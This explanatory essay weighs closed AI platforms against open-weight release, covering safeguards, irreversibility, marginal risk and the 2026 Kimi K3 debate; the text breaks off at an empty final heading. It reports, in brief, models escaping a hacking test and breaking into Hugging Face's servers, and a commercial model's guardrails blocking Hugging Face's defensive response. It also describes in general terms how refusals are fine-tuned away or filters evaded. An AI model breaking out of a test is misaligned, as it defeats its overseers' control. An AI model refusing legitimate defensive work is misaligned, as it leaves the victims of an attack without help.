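# The safety case for closed AI platforms and the challenge it poses to open-weight release

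## What open and closed release mean, and where safeguards sit

A company that has trained an AI model can make it available in two ways. In a closed release, it keeps the model on its own servers and answers requests over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. In an open release, it publishes the file that contains the model so that anyone can copy, run and change it, as the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai do. People who defend closed release on safety grounds argue that it lets the developer watch for misuse, ban users, fix faults or withdraw the model. People who defend open release reply that it lets outsiders inspect the model and build their own defences with it, and that leaving control with a few firms also carries risks. Much of the disagreement is about where the safeguards against misuse sit and whether a downloaded copy of the model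 includes them.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large calculation. It takes in text as numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, or parameters, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights are set by training, in which a program has the model predict the next fragment of a real text, compares the prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. After trillions of fragments, the weights hold whatever the model has learned. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it.

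OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models of moderate size. The larger has 116.8 billion weights, but most of them take up only about half a byte each, so the file is 60.8 GiB and fits on a laptop's disk. Training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. Running it takes one chip with 80 GB of memory. The developer bears the expense of training before publication, so anyone who downloads the file pays only for storage, hardware and electricity.

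A long first stage of training gives the model its general ability. In a shorter second stage, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Anyone who holds the weights can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected data, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, while someone else might train the refusals out, which produces a stripped model.

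### Degrees of openness

Some arrangements fall between a hosted service and full publication. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats openness as a spectrum and defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which itself publishes weights.

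| Form of release | What outsiders get | Who can change the weights | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Answers | The developer | All access |
| Gated download | The weights, after approval | Approved recipients | Future downloads, but copies only if recipients comply |
| Open weights | The weights | Anyone | Nothing that someone has already copied |
| Fully open source | Weights, training code, and the data or a detailed account of it | Anyone, who can also attempt to rebuild the model | Nothing that someone has already copied |

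The boundaries between open and closed release are not always firm. Some closed services let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can override the safety training that way too. Access to a gated download stays restricted only while every recipient keeps the file private.

People often call anything in the lower half of the table "open source", usually wrongly. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) used the term for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's largest model. In ordinary software, the source code is what a programmer needs to understand a program and rebuild it. The equivalent for a model includes its training code and a good account of its data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, included both requirements in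 its 2024 definition of open-source AI. Most frontier releases fall well short of that definition. Some developers cannot lawfully share their data, and few want to show competitors how they built their models.

Licences can also fall short of full openness. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to models if their revenue passes 20 million dollars over twelve months. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot itself consistently uses the term "open weight". According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), the company also published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code, so the release went somewhat beyond the weights.

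The distinction hardly matters for misuse, since a person needs only the weights to run or retrain a model. Data and training code matter more to an auditor tracing the source of a behaviour, or to a researcher trying to reproduce the model.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

A model-level safeguard is a protection trained into the weights. Examples are refusal and data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. OpenAI used both on gpt-oss. A system-level safeguard is a protection that whoever hosts the model runs around it, such as filters on requests and answers, identity checks, usage limits, monitoring and account bans. OpenAI titled its gpt-oss document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems that run gpt-oss. It warned that some of those people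 would have to add their own safeguards to match the protection on OpenAI's hosted products.

Suppose a man asks a closed model to write a program that will lock up a hospital's files for ransom. He normally needs an account, so the company offering the model may hold his email address, payment record and network address. His request goes to a server the company controls or licenses, where a filter can stop it before it reaches the model. If it gets past the filter, the model may refuse. If the model complies, another filter can check the answer before he receives it.

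The company can also keep a record of the exchange, which is useful even if every barrier has failed. Its staff can find the exchange a week later, connect it with others from the same account, close the account and inform the police. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic has banned and reported accounts for misuse and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. Such a fix reaches every user of the service at once. The man can still reword his request until the filters miss it, or open a new account. If he uses another firm's app, the developer may know very little about him.

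Now suppose he downloads an open-weight model. The site that distributes the file, often Hugging Face, can record the download and perhaps the account behind it, but not what he does next. The model runs on his own computer, so no filter checks his requests unless he installs one, and the only log is one he can delete. The model may still refuse a request, because its training to refuse is part of the weights, but he can rephrase the request as many times as he likes without anyone noticing. He can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, or download a version that someone else has already altered this way. Researchers call the difficulty of undoing a model-level safeguard its tamper resistance.

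The developer cannot ban him and, as Tse and colleagues observe, it cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source. It can publish a corrected version, but he can ignore it. That leaves ordinary police work after the attack, using evidence such as the malicious program, the ransom payment or a seized computer.

Many users of open-weight models take neither route. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download and needs about twenty 80 GB chips just to hold it in memory, so most people will rent it from a company that runs it for them. On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven such providers on the marketplace OpenRouter. These hosts can filter, log and ban much as a closed developer can. But each host sets its own rules, a banned customer can try another, and an attacker with enough money can run the model without a host. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that the misuse risk from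 the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They add that such an actor could remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users, though with a model of K3's size those users would still need to find the hardware or a willing host.

### Release runs one way

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release. Kimi K3 was closed for its first eleven days. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted at the launch on 16 July that outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run the model themselves. If Moonshot had found a serious fault in that time, it could have held the weights back. After it published them on 27 July, taking down the download page would not have removed the copies other people had already made.

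Supporters of open and closed release have little reason to dispute that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. OpenAI and Z.ai both publish weights, so neither gains by overstating the point. OpenAI writes that it can neither add mitigations to gpt-oss nor revoke access after release, and Z.ai put its name to a framework that calls open-weight release "one-directional".

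People disagree about how much follows from this. One consequence is that a developer has to judge a model before release by what other people could turn it into. Worst-case testing does this by removing the safeguards, training the model for misuse and measuring what it can then do. Tse and colleagues go further and argue for a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed service has controls that can reduce the risk.

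It also makes sense to publish the weights last, because publication can't be reversed. In a staged release, the developer gives access first to vetted testers, then through a hosted service, and publishes the weights at the end or not at all. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, citing the risks of dual-use abilities, such as finding software flaws, which help both defenders and attackers. Security partners tested the model in controlled settings before wider access began, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

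Keeping a model closed stops people from downloading it, but does not stop another developer from training and publishing one just as capable. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. If the lag is short, withholding the model achieves little. For the same reason, many analysts ask about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. This risk is very small if everybody already has an equivalent model, even though the release cannot be undone.

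### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The argument predates ChatGPT by several years. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator named GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It first released a version with 124 million weights, then larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. In a paper quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI explained that staggering the releases left time for risk analysis and let it use findings from the smaller models to guide decisions on the larger ones.

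The results were ambiguous. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 on their own. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, yet by November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That could be because the release was careful or because the model was harmless. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

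In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) presented the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a permissive licence. By then, Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1 had made open weights a serious alternative to closed models. With GPT-2, OpenAI had released smaller versions first to see what outsiders would do with them. This time, it fine-tuned the larger model itself for biological and cyber misuse, and reported that even then the model stayed below the "High" capability level in its safety policy. It also compared the model with existing open ones and concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

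In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI conceded that its model trailed the strongest closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the gap looked small enough to alarm American officials. Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI* recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put sanctions "on the table", along with places on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. He accused Chinese firms of stealing intellectual property through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation does not require access to weights, so keeping a model closed does not prevent it. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that Moonshot denied the charge and that several researchers doubted it was technically plausible.

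American opinion split along commercial lines as much as over safety. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI who had earlier advised President Trump, wrote that he was surprised China still allowed the release of models this good, "given potential risks". He also suggested that the administration's best move would be to create regulatory risk around using Chinese open-weight models, though he later called this a prediction, not a recommendation. According to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026), David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called such tactics "completely unacceptable" and accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published a letter defending open weights on 24 July, and Anthropic, which had not signed, responded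 with its own statement within days. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, while the White House was reportedly still considering restrictions.

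## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities behind a closed platform

The safety argument for closed platforms concerns a few dangerous abilities, chiefly helping someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Many of the people who make it have no objection to publishing weaker models. In its strongest form, it has six premises:

1. Some abilities that AI models have, or may soon have, could let a small number of people cause mass harm.
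2. System-level safeguards on a closed service reduce that harm.
3. Publishing the weights removes those safeguards for every user at once.
4. A developer cannot undo a release.
5. People who would misuse the model could not soon get an equally capable one elsewhere.
6. The harm that closure prevents outweighs the benefits that release would bring.

The conclusion is that a model with such abilities should stay on a platform where someone can govern its use.

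The first five premises are factual, although the first and fifth are partly forecasts. The sixth is a judgment, because no measurement can settle how to weigh a small chance of disaster against steady benefits to businesses, researchers and defenders. The fourth premise alone does not establish the conclusion, because an irreversible release can still be worth making.

### The evidence for the factual premises

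*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives an early and detailed version of the argument. It focuses on "extreme risks", meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. The paper says that the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose such risks, but advises developers to assume that the next generation might.

The evidence of dangerous AI capabilities is now stronger for hacking than for biology. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander writes that AI models have already shown they can hack effectively. He adds that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents by non-state groups is zero. However, those attackers had no capable AI assistant, so their failures are limited evidence about future attackers.

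The argument for closed platforms does not require perfect safeguards. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, that attackers may get around its filters and monitoring, and that its checks on customers vary with how they access the model. An imperfect filter may still stop an unskilled attacker, though how much harm these safeguards prevent in practice is an empirical question.

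Seger and colleagues illustrate the loss of safeguards with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter anyone could remove by deleting a single line of code. They also note that a company offering fine-tuning as a service can inspect the training data its customers upload. Nobody can do that when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model at home.

The least disputed premise is that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which weighs the benefits of open models as well as their risks, states this without qualification.

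A closed platform offers protection only while the developer can keep the model's weights from being stolen or leaked. Meta at first gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but Seger and colleagues recount that the weights leaked within a week.

### A danger found after launch

Irreversibility matters most when a developer learns of a danger only after launch. Suppose two developers launch the same model on the same day, one as a closed service and the other as open weights. The numbers here are invented. The model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability the testers missed. If it does, criminals discover the ability after three months and then cause 100 units of harm a month. To isolate the effect of withdrawal, assume the closed service's safeguards prevent none of this harm.

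The closed developer notices the misuse and takes the model offline after half a month, by which time criminals have done 50 units of harm. The open developer can only issue a warning, so the misuse continues until potential victims have put defences in place, which takes a year and allows 1,200 units of harm. If the danger is real, open release adds 1,150 units of harm. Since there is only a 10% chance of that, the expected additional harm is 115 units.

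Open release also has benefits that a closed service lacks. For instance, a hospital can run the model on private records, and researchers can study it directly. Suppose these benefits are worth 7 units a month. Over the fifteen months from launch until the defences are ready, they come to 105 units, slightly less than the 115 units of average harm, so the model should stay closed. At 8 units a month, the benefits would total 120 units and favour release.

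Now suppose that another developer publishes an equally capable model, with the same flaw, seven months after the first launch. From then on, criminals have the ability whatever the first developer does. Keeping the first model closed prevents an average of only three and a half months of misuse, or 35 units of harm. Releasing it also brings less benefit, because everyone can use the rival model after seven months, but the benefit is still 49 units.

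| Invented case | Misuse added by open release | Average extra harm | Extra benefit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No equal model appears; benefits of 7 a month | 11.5 months | 115 | 105 | Keep closed |
| No equal model appears; benefits of 8 a month | 11.5 months | 115 | 120 | Release |
| Equal open model after seven months; benefits of 7 a month | 3.5 months | 35 | 49 | Release |

Even with a short capability lag, as in the last case, keeping the model closed becomes the better choice again if the chance of a hidden danger is above 14%.

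The example omits the drawbacks of withdrawing a model. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026. The White House had flagged a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed its severity. No government could have withdrawn downloaded weights in this way. But if Anthropic was right about the vulnerability, its customers lost access to the models for little reason.

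### Who withholding a model delays

The example treats all criminals alike, but some can find a substitute much faster than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at its own yearly rate, λ, for example by stealing a model, distilling one or waiting for a foreign release. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). Multiplying that chance by the model's usefulness to the group gives the capability that release would add at that date.

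Commey's illustrative annual rates of finding a substitute for a withheld model are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At these rates, an attacker would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, and a defender would have a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, withholding it hinders defenders more. If it is much more useful for attack, withholding it can hinder attackers more.

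Opportunistic attackers, by contrast, have little money or skill to find another route to the capability. Their rate of finding one is close to zero, so release gives them almost the whole capability. Closure is therefore more likely to hold back a lone amateur than a foreign intelligence service.

The argument for closed platforms is weaker for the largest models, because the groups that can afford to run them are also more likely to have another way of getting the same capabilities.

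Commey also compares permanent control with three policies that end in release, across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent control is best in 18.3% of them. This share is not a probability, and it depends heavily on the ranges chosen, falling to 7.7% with narrower ranges and rising to 32.3% with wider ones. How the share changes with each assumption is more informative. It rises from 2.5% where opportunistic misuse is lowest to 38.2% where such misuse is highest, and falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of release go from the bottom of their range to the top. Faster substitution by sophisticated attackers has a smaller effect, lowering the share from 25.3% to 12.9%.

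Some of those lost benefits are defensive. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, the site that distributes many open-weight models. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face tried to use a commercial model to respond to the attack, but the model's guardrails blocked the work. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A closed platform's safeguards hindered the victim in this case, though we can't tell from one case how often that happens.

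TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Alexander puts the gap at about six months. On either figure, a company that withholds a model alone gains little time. Alexander sees some value in the gap if open models ever threaten to escape human control. If the closed models were aligned by then, meaning that they reliably acted as people intended, they would have six months to warn of the danger and prepare for it. A rule could keep the gap open for longer if it bound every developer, including Chinese ones.

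### Anthropic's statement of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's position on open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His main concern was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He considered it irrelevant whether such a government published the weights, and suggested that the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret.

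His second concern was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would have serious alignment problems. He wrote that open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, since developers struggle to put lasting safeguards on them or to see what people do with them, and nobody can withdraw them after release. But he thought testing should establish whether the risk was in fact higher and whether developers could reduce it.

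He saw no safety benefit in stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thought China might agree to limited cooperation because it also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons.

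Amodei agreed with much of the industry letter defending open weights, including its points about access, competition and customers' control. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders over attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave biology as an example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building defences would take years even in the best case. He wanted to use testing to answer this question too.

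Seger and colleagues had given more general reasons for the same doubt. When developers publish the code of ordinary software, many people can look for bugs, and a patch usually fixes whatever they find. Flaws in an AI model take longer to investigate and often have no simple fix. Even when one exists, the developer cannot make everyone who has adapted the model install it.

Amodei's statement calls for a test but does not conclude that dangerous models must stay closed. Its main text does not specify how capable a model must be to need testing, or what should happen to an open model that fails. If open models that failed could not be released, the policy would ban some open-weight models but not the whole category.

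### Some models or all frontier models

Seger and colleagues claim that some models "will be too risky to open-source, at least initially", which is a narrower claim than that frontier models should generally stay closed. They expect that some of the risky models could become safe to publish as society's defences improve. Until then, they recommend giving researchers and auditors access suited to their work, which would recover part of the benefit of openness.

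In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for shared standards with clear thresholds for open release. They point out that OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse before publishing it, while DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. They also want open models to survive, and fear that a single serious misuse could turn the public against open models.

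Fewer people make the broader claim. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came close to it in 2023, soon after leaving Google. In Tech Monitor's *Open source LLMs could make artificial intelligence more dangerous*, he says that if AI does turn out to be dangerous, the safer course may be to leave its development to a handful of large firms, ideally spread across different countries, which would also work out how to control it.

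The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was blunter in *AI #179 Part 2* (July 2026), where one heading reads "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He also argues that no law can deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government finds. This second argument supports keeping the government's power to block a release, which a supporter of the narrower claim could also accept.

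The best reason for the broader claim is that tests miss some of a model's abilities. Seger and colleagues note that developers have sometimes discovered abilities only after deploying a model, so any new frontier model might have the hidden danger in the worked example. But a general rule gives up the benefits of many models that would have turned out to be harmless. It also needs constant revision, because a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next.

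Alexander found nobody who admitted to leading a campaign against open weights, and says most AI safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral. He is also neutral. He doubts that open weights can last, but he would wait for a visible disaster before restricting them, because he expects the damage to grow in steps and governments to react quickly to the first serious disaster. He concedes that bioterrorism might not follow this pattern, because attempts are so rare and AI progress is so fast that models could go from slightly useful to devastating before anyone tried to use them in an attack.

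Another problem with his approach is that a ban passed after the first attack would stop new releases but would not recall the weights the attacker used, or any others already published. Waiting is much safer if defenders can repair the damage and fix the weakness than if the same weights can help with a second attack.

### The charge of self-interest

Closed developers have a commercial reason to make this argument, because a downloadable model of similar quality threatens their sales. Anthropic says in its prospectus that "substantially all of our revenue" comes from its AI tools, according to TechCentral.ie. The same article reports that open models handled 13% of the text passing through the developer platform Vercel in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there.

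*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accusing Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping the rules to suit one's own company. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* reports that after Anthropic declined to sign the 2026 letter, Sacks said the industry needed to watch the company "like a hawk".

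Amodei replied in his statement that a ban on Chinese open-weight models "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal". He also opposed the ban, which is better evidence of his motives than his own account of them.

Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for years, judged that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe what they say about the dangers. Anthropic's critics also have interests at stake. Mint notes that Mark Zuckerberg's warnings against regulation also protected Meta's work on open-weight models, and that Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, would lose sales under the chip controls Amodei wants.

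Signing the letter doesn't prove much either. OpenAI and Google signed it although they too depend on selling access to closed models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that OpenAI is said to be lobbying against open weights anyway. In any case, the argument does not depend on the motives of the companies that use it. Seger and her co-authors, most of them at universities and research institutes, made it with no model to sell.

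The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* makes a more careful version of the charge. It accepts that Amodei has not called for a ban, but argues that the mandatory testing and crackdown on distillation he supports could still significantly restrict open models. Even identical tests could affect the two kinds of developer differently. If a closed model proves dangerous, its developer can add a filter and keep selling access, but a developer that wants to publish weights can't rely on a filter because users can remove it. This difference in treatment would reflect a real difference in risk if filters on closed services do prevent serious harm, though critics could call it a bias towards closed companies.

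## The case for open weights and its answer to the safety argument

Defenders of open weights rarely deny that people can misuse a published model. They argue that a release often adds little to existing dangers, and that letting a few companies control the most powerful models is also dangerous.

### The letter of July 2026

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter that Anthropic declined to sign, sets out the case for open weights in its supporters' own terms. It had about 25 signatories on its first day, 24 July, according to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that Microsoft organised the letter and that it had 235 signatories by 2 August.

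Much of the letter is about economics. A university or a small business can build on an advanced open model without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. When many organisations can adapt and host the same models, developers face more competition, and so do sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications. Customers can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their work and avoid depending on one supplier.

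That independence exists because the developer cannot take the weights back. This irreversibility, which the safety argument treats as the main drawback of open release, guarantees that a hospital that has built its record-keeping around a model can keep using it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes a 2025 paper that calls open weights "likely essential" for protection against a company changing its strategy. The guarantee covers only the version the hospital already has, since the developer can still keep its next model closed.

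The signatories concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They consider prohibition the wrong response. They write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". With open weights, many researchers can examine a model, find its faults and develop safeguards. The signatories also claim that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

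This answers the American officials then considering a ban on Chinese models. It is a weaker answer to people who want to withhold only the few most dangerous models, because they don't propose a general ban on open weights. The letter asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That approach, like Scott Alexander's plan to wait for a visible disaster, suits fraud or minor hacking better than biological weapons.

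The companies that signed the letter have commercial interests, as closed developers do. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia sells more widely if many small companies build AI, and that Meta's open Llama models undercut its closed rivals without hurting its advertising business. The letter defends distillation as a common technique, and OpenAI signed it despite having accused DeepSeek of breaching OpenAI's terms by distilling its models. On the closed side, Anthropic prefers measures that favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. Non-profit groups such as the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI also signed the letter, so money doesn't explain all of its support.

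Not all the signatories think closed models are a mistake. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote when he shared the letter that the world "needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models".

### Marginal risk

The claim that a release adds little danger compares two possible worlds. In one, the developer publishes the weights. In the other it does not, but search engines, hacking tools and other developers' models remain available. The marginal risk is the difference in expected harm:

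marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that broad agreement had emerged that marginal risk, the risk a release adds compared with not releasing the model, was the right measure for judging openness. An open model adds little marginal risk by repeating facts about a virus that anyone can find online. Marginal risk can also be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

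The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends on what the developer would otherwise do. If it would offer the same model as a closed service, release should be compared with that service, including misuse by people who get past its filters. If it would shelve the model, there would be no such misuse, so the marginal risk of release is higher.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps:

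1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could offset the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They apply the steps to altered sexual images of real people made without their consent, and find a considerable marginal risk. The perpetrators are usually individuals or online groups, and their targets include acquaintances as well as public figures. Before open image models existed, people had long used Photoshop for this abuse, and a Telegram bot had used an earlier technique to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Existing defences consisted largely of getting the images removed from online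 platforms, which the non-profit Stop NCII helped to coordinate.

Open models made the problem worse because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person. Once someone shared the fine-tuned model, people with no photo-editing skills could use it. A closed image service could refuse such requests, while users of an open model could easily get around its safeguards. There were already several cases with clear victims.

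New defences could only partly help. Many general-purpose image models could run on a phone or laptop, so authorities generally could not stop their spread. They could still act against models made specifically for this abuse and against people who distributed the images. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that people would keep using existing models even if later ones had robust safeguards, and that abusers could move to small or encrypted platforms.

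Their other example is the automated search for software flaws, where they found that open models posed a low marginal risk as of February 2024. Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. Defenders could use the same tools to find and patch flaws, and many companies paid outsiders to report bugs. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this purpose. It was also unclear whether a closed service could reliably stop criminals, because an attacker's request to find a flaw looks much like a defender's.

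That finding is now out of date. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws. An open model with the same ability would need a new assessment. Tse and colleagues also warn that a comparison made on release day does not show what people will do with a model after further fine-tuning, and they want developers to decide in advance what should trigger another evaluation.

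Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete, including Seger and her co-authors' discussion of cyberattacks. They said this meant the six studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society, but did not make them wrong.

Supporters of open release can take this as a reason not to restrict it. A cautious regulator can answer that nobody has shown the marginal risk to be small either, and that a mistaken release cannot be undone. The framework does not settle who bears the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that it does not weigh the benefits of release against the risks and cannot account for unforeseen dangers. Better data would narrow the dispute, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that systematic data on the prevalence and severity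 of AI-related harms remained limited for most risks.

### How small increments add up

Several releases can together cause a lot of harm even if each has a small marginal risk. Suppose a certain kind of crime causes 100 units of harm a year before any capable AI model exists, and each new open model adds 6. The developer of the tenth model compares it with the ninth and reports an increase of 6 units, or about 4%. Compared with the world before AI, the increase from all ten models is 60%.

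*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this as a choice between two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use, and warns that with post-AI baselines every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, calls the same problem "risk creep". It also notes that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones continue.

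The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* states the objection most harshly and applies it to all frontier AI, open or closed. A developer can make each marginal risk look smaller by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10%. The author compares this to a laboratory that excuses its careless handling of dangerous viruses by pointing to another laboratory that is just as careless.

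A reader of the post offered a calculation in which a developer's marginal risk is small even though the total risk is high. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 10% chance of being safe. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 72%. A second raises it to 86.4%, and a third to about 89.3%. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, so it could truthfully call its marginal risk small.

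Closed developers reason this way too. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies' safety policies took account of competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI's policy allowed something similar if the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI announced it publicly, and its safeguards stayed stronger than the rival's. A release without adequate safeguards could therefore lead closed developers to weaken their own.

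Williams and colleagues also question whether another dangerous model adds no risk when an equally capable one already exists. For misuse, this is true only if criminals know about the existing model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using the two together. If the existing model is obscure and hard to run, the first two conditions may not hold, so a well-known and convenient equivalent could still increase misuse. Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because models often have different strengths.

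The best reply to the accumulation objection is that marginal risks measured properly do not hide the total. If R₀ is the risk before AI and Rₙ is the risk after *n* releases, then:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

If someone records every increment, they add up to the total increase. Whether the increment or the total matters depends on the decision. The developer of the tenth model in the example cannot withdraw the first nine, so withholding its own prevents at most 6 units of harm a year, and fewer if a rival soon publishes an equivalent. A government writing a rule for all future releases could prevent many increments at once, so it should consider their sum.

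The reply is less reassuring for open models than for closed ones. If the total risk becomes too high, closed developers can strengthen their filters or withdraw their models. Nobody can withdraw the nine open models, so the total will fall only if defences improve or criminals lose interest. A limit on total risk therefore has to take effect before the risk reaches it. One possible limit, suggested in the LessWrong post, is on how fast a developer may increase the risk.

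It is also unclear who would keep count. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse, partly by comparing it with existing models. Özcan and colleagues call that approach "a moving target" because each company sets its own standard without outside oversight.

### Concentrated control as a safety risk

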